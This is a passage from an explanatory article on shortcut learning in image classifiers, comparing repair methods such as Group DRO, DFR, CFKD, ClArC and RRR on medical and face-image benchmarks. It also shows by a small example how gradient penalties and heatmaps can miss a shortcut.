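Training a new classifier on the same representation may not help. Suppose one number in the representation is 10 if an X-ray has a certain stamp and 0 if it doesn't, while another differs by only 0.1 between healthy and diseased lungs. To change the score by 1, the classifier needs a weight of 0.1 for the stamp but 10 for the lungs. Training usually penalises large weights, so the classifier will rely more on the stamp as long as the stamp predicts the label. The stamp would lose this advantage if it were equally common in the training images of both classes. But if pretraining has discarded the difference between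 the lungs altogether, no classifier that receives only the representation can recover it.

Further training doesn't necessarily remove the fault either. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, states in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP. This is likely, but PubMedCLIP also learned by matching images with captions, which could have reinforced that reliance.

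Kauffmann and colleagues therefore recommend repairing the pretrained model, because otherwise the developers of every classifier built on it have to find and fix the same fault. This makes sense for a fault like sensitivity to noise, which is rarely useful. It is less clear whether to remove sensitivity to text or faces, because they are artifacts in some tasks but evidence in others.

### Hospitals in tissue images

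Later studies of pretrained models for tissue images found a similar problem without using LRP. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten such models, and all of them strongly represented the hospital an image came from, which affects the image's staining and other details. The study traced errors in classifiers built on these models to images of other classes from the same hospital. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) cites findings like these as evidence that neither larger models nor training without labels solves the problem.

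Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, repaired the pretrained models themselves, as Kauffmann and colleagues recommend. They used an index, where higher is better, of how far biology, rather than the hospital, determines which images a model represents as similar. Fine-tuning raised the average of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, and the weakest model, Phikon-v2, from 0.47 to 0.81. Phikon-v2's representations of one set of lymph node images were grouped by hospital before fine-tuning and by whether the tissue contained cancer afterwards. None of the hospitals in that set had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

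After the repair, the average score on a benchmark of 63 diagnostic and prognostic tasks rose from 54.9% to 56.6%, and all ten models improved. The researchers work for Waiv, the company that released two of the repaired models, so an independent test would be useful. They already knew that scanners and stains cause problems, so they didn't need heatmaps to find the artifact.

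## Ways of removing a learned shortcut, compared

The tissue-image models were repaired without heatmaps, and several general methods also remove shortcuts without explaining any predictions. The case for relevance-guided repair therefore depends on whether it works better than these methods on the same faulty networks.

### Where a repair can intervene

*Beyond Explaining* (Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2022) sorts the ways of improving a model with explanations by what they change. *From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI* (Samek, 2024) gives examples of methods that change the data, the features, the loss or the gradient. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) also lists methods that change the model itself.

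| What changes | What the explanation contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Shows which examples to add, alter or drop | Pasting the copyright tag into photographs without horses |
| Features | Shows which activations to shift or suppress | A-ClArC, P-ClArC |
| Loss | Gives training a quantity to penalise | RRR, RR-ClArC |
| Gradient | Rescales the adjustment that each weight receives | Scaling adjustments by the relevance of each weight |
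| Finished model | Shows which parts to remove | Removing the filters in CLIP that respond to text |

Weber and colleagues conclude that success depends on the network, the data and the explanation method, among other things.

Removing a learned shortcut takes outside information about what counts as an artifact, because an explanation alone doesn't show which evidence is unwanted. The methods differ mainly in the form of information they need. *IMPACTX* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier, then adds a second branch that learns to reproduce the classifier's heatmaps for the correct class and helps with the final classification. This involves no person, and it raised accuracy on three collections of small photographs. But if the first classifier relied on a copyright tag, its heatmaps would include the tag, and the second branch could strengthen the shortcut.

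### Repairs that need no explanation

Many of these methods sort the training images into groups by class and artifact. Suppose a network has to recognise blond hair, and nearly all the blond people in its training photographs are women. The four groups are blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. A network that uses a person's sex as a shortcut does badly on blond men, but they are so rare that its overall accuracy stays high. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the group where it does worst, and average group accuracy, which gives every group the same weight.

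Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) tries to improve the network's performance on the group where it does worst. Suppose 98 photographs each have a loss (the error that training reduces) of 0.1, and two others each have a loss of 3. The average is only 0.158, so ordinary training does little to improve the predictions for those two. Group DRO computes a loss for each group and gives more weight to groups with high losses. It needs a group label for every image, and strong limits on the size of the network's weights so that the network doesn't memorise the rare images.

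Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small dataset with groups of equal size. It assumes the network has learned the right features along with the shortcut but gives the shortcut too much weight.

Just Train Twice needs group labels only for a small validation set, which is used to choose settings. It trains one network, treats the training images that network misclassifies as the rare group, and gives them more weight when training a second network. Invariant risk minimisation is designed to learn features that predict the class equally well in data from different sources, such as several hospitals.

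### Altering pictures until the prediction flips

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses explanations, but not relevance. A counterfactual is a version of a picture that someone has changed as little as possible to make the network predict another class. Bender, Delzer and colleagues describe the method in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. In one of their tests, a network had to recognise smiling faces, and most smiling faces in the training photographs had a bolder watermark than the others. CFKD then works like this:

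1. An image generator alters a photograph of an unsmiling person until the network predicts "smiling".
2. A teacher, who can be a person, compares the two versions and decides whether the person is now smiling.
3. If the mouth has changed, the network used the right evidence, and the altered picture isn't needed. If only the watermark has become bolder, the picture joins the training set with the label "not smiling".
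4. The network trains again on the extended set.

The added pictures show unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, the combination that was rare in the original data. CFKD works even if the original data contain no such pictures, whereas Group DRO and DFR need some pictures from every group.

CFKD needs a good image generator, because invisible noise can also flip a prediction. Bender and colleagues use SCE, which keeps its images realistic with a diffusion model trained on the same photographs and makes each further version of a picture change something new. With three other generators, CFKD didn't improve a network for tissue images.

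In most experiments the teacher was an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the misleading correlation. On the simplest task, a human teacher also improved the network. A teacher that decided at random reduced the network's accuracy to chance, so the gain comes from the teacher's judgments, not just the extra pictures.

The table gives average group accuracy in percent. The follicles come from rat ovaries, and researchers count them to test whether chemicals are toxic. Growing follicles have extra cell layers and are usually larger, but size doesn't define the class.

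| Task | Artifact | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Boldness of watermark | 51.3 | 53.0 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital | 55.3 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
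| Stage of follicle | Size | 65.9 | 73.3 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best on four of the five tasks, but its margin on blond hair was only 1.6 points, so Bender and colleagues exaggerate when they call the margin wide on all four. CFKD led DFR by 6.8 points on the network trained from scratch, but by only 1.6 to 2.3 points on classifiers built on UNI, a pretrained model for tissue images.

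### Five methods on the same networks

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender extended the comparison in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They added worst-group accuracy, a second version of most tasks, and a test with labels from SpRAy. Both had worked on the CFKD paper, and most of the earlier figures reappear in their study, so it is not an independent test of CFKD.

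The networks were ResNet-18s trained from scratch on 800 images, with 200 more for validation. In the symmetric version of each task, 98% of one class had the artifact and 98% of the other didn't. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had it but only 2% of the other. The rare 2% of a class therefore amounted to eight training images and two validation images. For features such as sex, the choice of which value counts as the artifact is arbitrary. The follicle collection, with 1,507 images, was too small to rearrange in this way and was used unchanged.

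The methods received different kinds of help:

| Method | Information about the artifact | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | Group labels for 32 training images (372 for follicles) | Last layer, a few rounds |
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training images | Whole network, often several hundred rounds |
| P-ClArC | Artifact labels for training images of one class | Up to 25 rounds |
| RR-ClArC | Artifact labels for training images of one class | Over 200 rounds in some cases |
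| CFKD | Judgments by an oracle trained on balanced data | Last layer, up to 20 rounds |

All methods except CFKD also used group labels in the validation set to choose their settings. These are the worst-group accuracies in percent with correct labels:

| Task | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
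| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
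| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Average of the nine | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally do better than the others. RR-ClArC and CFKD did better on worst-group accuracy, but P-ClArC did no better than Group DRO. P-ClArC did beat Group DRO on average group accuracy, with a mean of 75.2% against 71.3%.

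CFKD's results need the most caution. Delzer and Bender stress that it uses no group labels, but its oracle was trained on data in which all groups were the same size. Anyone with such data can train on it directly or use it for DFR, and the comparison includes neither option. A human teacher would remove the need for balanced data but would have to judge about 4,000 altered images per task, four for each training and validation image. On the asymmetric tissue images, CFKD reduced performance on the worst group. The researchers couldn't work out why because they lacked the expertise to judge the altered tissue.

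DFR, by contrast, was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images. Its inventors advise using images that the network has never seen, and in their own experiments the balanced set was a quarter the size of the training set. Here, on most tasks, the network already classified all 32 reused images correctly, so the last layer had almost nothing to learn from them. With 93 images per group on the follicles, DFR reached an average group accuracy of 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. The 2025 paper had reported only 73.3% for DFR on the same collection. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, since it normally trains a network from the start and here had to correct one that was already trained.

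Choosing the settings was a problem for every method that relied on the validation labels. A group with two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, and a network that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time. P-ClArC had at least 52 combinations of settings, so some were bound to look good by luck. On the follicles, its chosen version had an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test images, but changing only how the concept activation vector was computed would have given 81.1%. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the symmetric smiling task was 4.8% with correct labels but 40.8% with partly wrong ones. Differences of a few points in the table are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

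RR-ClArC beat P-ClArC on seven of the nine tests, in line with Dreyer and colleagues' results. They had trained RR-ClArC for a fixed ten rounds, but in this comparison it often needed far more. Small changes in its settings also altered the results drastically, and settings that worked on one task failed on another. Delzer and Bender did not confirm the earlier claim that a small balanced set is enough for DFR, although eight images per group is an extreme case.

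### When the labels come from SpRAy

When correct artifact labels are available, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC don't use relevance. They need only the labels, the activations and, for RR-ClArC, the gradient. Relevance matters when nobody has labelled the artifact and SpRAy has to find the groups, so only the tests with SpRAy's labels show what relevance contributes.

SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine tests. Because automatic clustering almost never worked, the researchers outlined clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps, knowing what the artifact was. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have done it. The labels were nearly perfect for the squares. For smiling faces, SpRAy assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling people with bold watermarks, but only 20% of those images had such a watermark.

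SpRAy did find the copyright tag on the horse photographs, but that tag was either present or absent, whereas every face had a watermark and only its boldness varied. The rare groups were also tiny. In some of the failures, SpRAy may have found other features that the networks were using. It often grouped the blond-hair photographs by background colour, and the tissue images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. The researchers had no labels to test whether the networks used these features.

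The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the five tests for which SpRAy's labels were usable. The average was 22.3% without correction and 64.1% with CFKD, which doesn't need those labels.

| Labels | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44.0 | 51.2 | 52.0 | 57.8 |
| From SpRAy | 38.6 | 48.7 | 41.1 | 48.4 |

Group DRO and RR-ClArC both more than doubled worst-group accuracy with SpRAy's labels, so relevance can be a useful source of labels. With these labels, RR-ClArC no longer led Group DRO in worst-group accuracy, though it still led in average group accuracy, at 75.8% against 70.2%. Based on these results, someone mainly concerned with rare cases has no reason to prefer RR-ClArC, which is the more complicated method.

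### Penalising explanations, and networks that hide a shortcut

RRR, one of the repairs tried on the skin-lesion images, penalises the explanation during training. Ross and others proposed it in 2017 with this loss:

L = ordinary loss + λ Σ_i (m_i ∂f/∂x_i)²

The mask m_i is 1 for pixels that should not matter and 0 for the rest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the gradients at three pixels are 2, 0.5 and −1 and the mask covers only the third, the sum is 1. The network can lower this sum by becoming less sensitive to the third pixel. Rieger and others proposed a similar penalty on attribution scores in 2020. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* penalises LRP relevance in the image background.

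A network can satisfy such gradient penalties and still use the shortcut. For example, a pixel x might be 1 when a logo is present and 0 when it is absent. One hidden neuron computes 2x − 0.5, another computes 2x − 1.5, and both replace negative results with zero. The score is the first neuron's output minus the second's, which is 0 without the logo and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 with it. The gradient is 0 in both cases, because the score changes only when x is between 0.25 and 0.75, and x is always 0 or 1. The penalty is therefore zero, although the logo alone determines the score.

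The heatmap can also fail to show the shortcut. Under the basic rule, with biases in the denominator, the logo pixel receives 2 through the first neuron and −2 through the second, so its relevance is 0 and the biases absorb the score. A developer could deliberately use such a penalty to hide a shortcut, but ordinary training might also hide one, since the penalty is low for any network with small gradients in the masked area. RRR's result on the skin-lesion images with added text may be a mild case of this, since the text lost most of its relevance in VGG-16 but accuracy stayed low.

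A second explanation method can help. In the example, the alpha-beta rule with β = 0 assigns the logo pixel a relevance of 1, but someone could penalise that rule's relevance too. Tests that edit the picture are harder to evade, because removing the logo changes the score from 1 to 0 whatever the heatmap looks like. Worst-group accuracy on real images measures the damage directly. RR-ClArC's penalty has the same weakness, since it also applies only to tiny changes, so it matters that Delzer and Bender judged the method by accuracy.

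Adding logos to pictures of every class during training addresses the shortcut more directly. The network in the example would then give wrong scores on some training pictures, and the ordinary loss would penalise those errors.

### Choosing a repair

Changing the data is the best choice when the artifact is easy to add, remove or balance, as padding is. This method needs no masks or concept activation vectors, and anyone can check the result by counting how often the artifact appears in each class.

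DFR and Group DRO suit collections with reliable group labels and enough images of the rare combinations. In earlier studies that Delzer and Bender cite, both did well when the rare groups had several hundred images, and the follicle results suggest that about a hundred may be enough for DFR. DFR is worth trying first because it trains only one layer for a few rounds.

A penalty on explanations makes sense if someone can outline the artifact, such as a ruler beside a mole. It is no use for hospital staining, which affects the same pixels as the cancer. RR-ClArC can handle such artifacts and can be limited to the classes where they are misleading, but it needs enough validation images to choose its settings. P-ClArC takes only a minute or two and raised average group accuracy in every test here, though it can erase useful evidence along with the artifact.

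CFKD is the most promising option when nobody knows what the artifact is, or when the data contain no counterexamples. It requires a good image generator and a teacher who can judge the altered pictures, and the number of pictures to generate grows quickly when there are more than two classes. The comparison did not include methods that rescale gradients or remove parts of a network.

For every method whose settings are chosen by group accuracy, a few dozen more labelled images of the rare groups would probably help more than a better correction method. If no more are available, trying only a few settings is safer than searching hundreds for the best score on two images.
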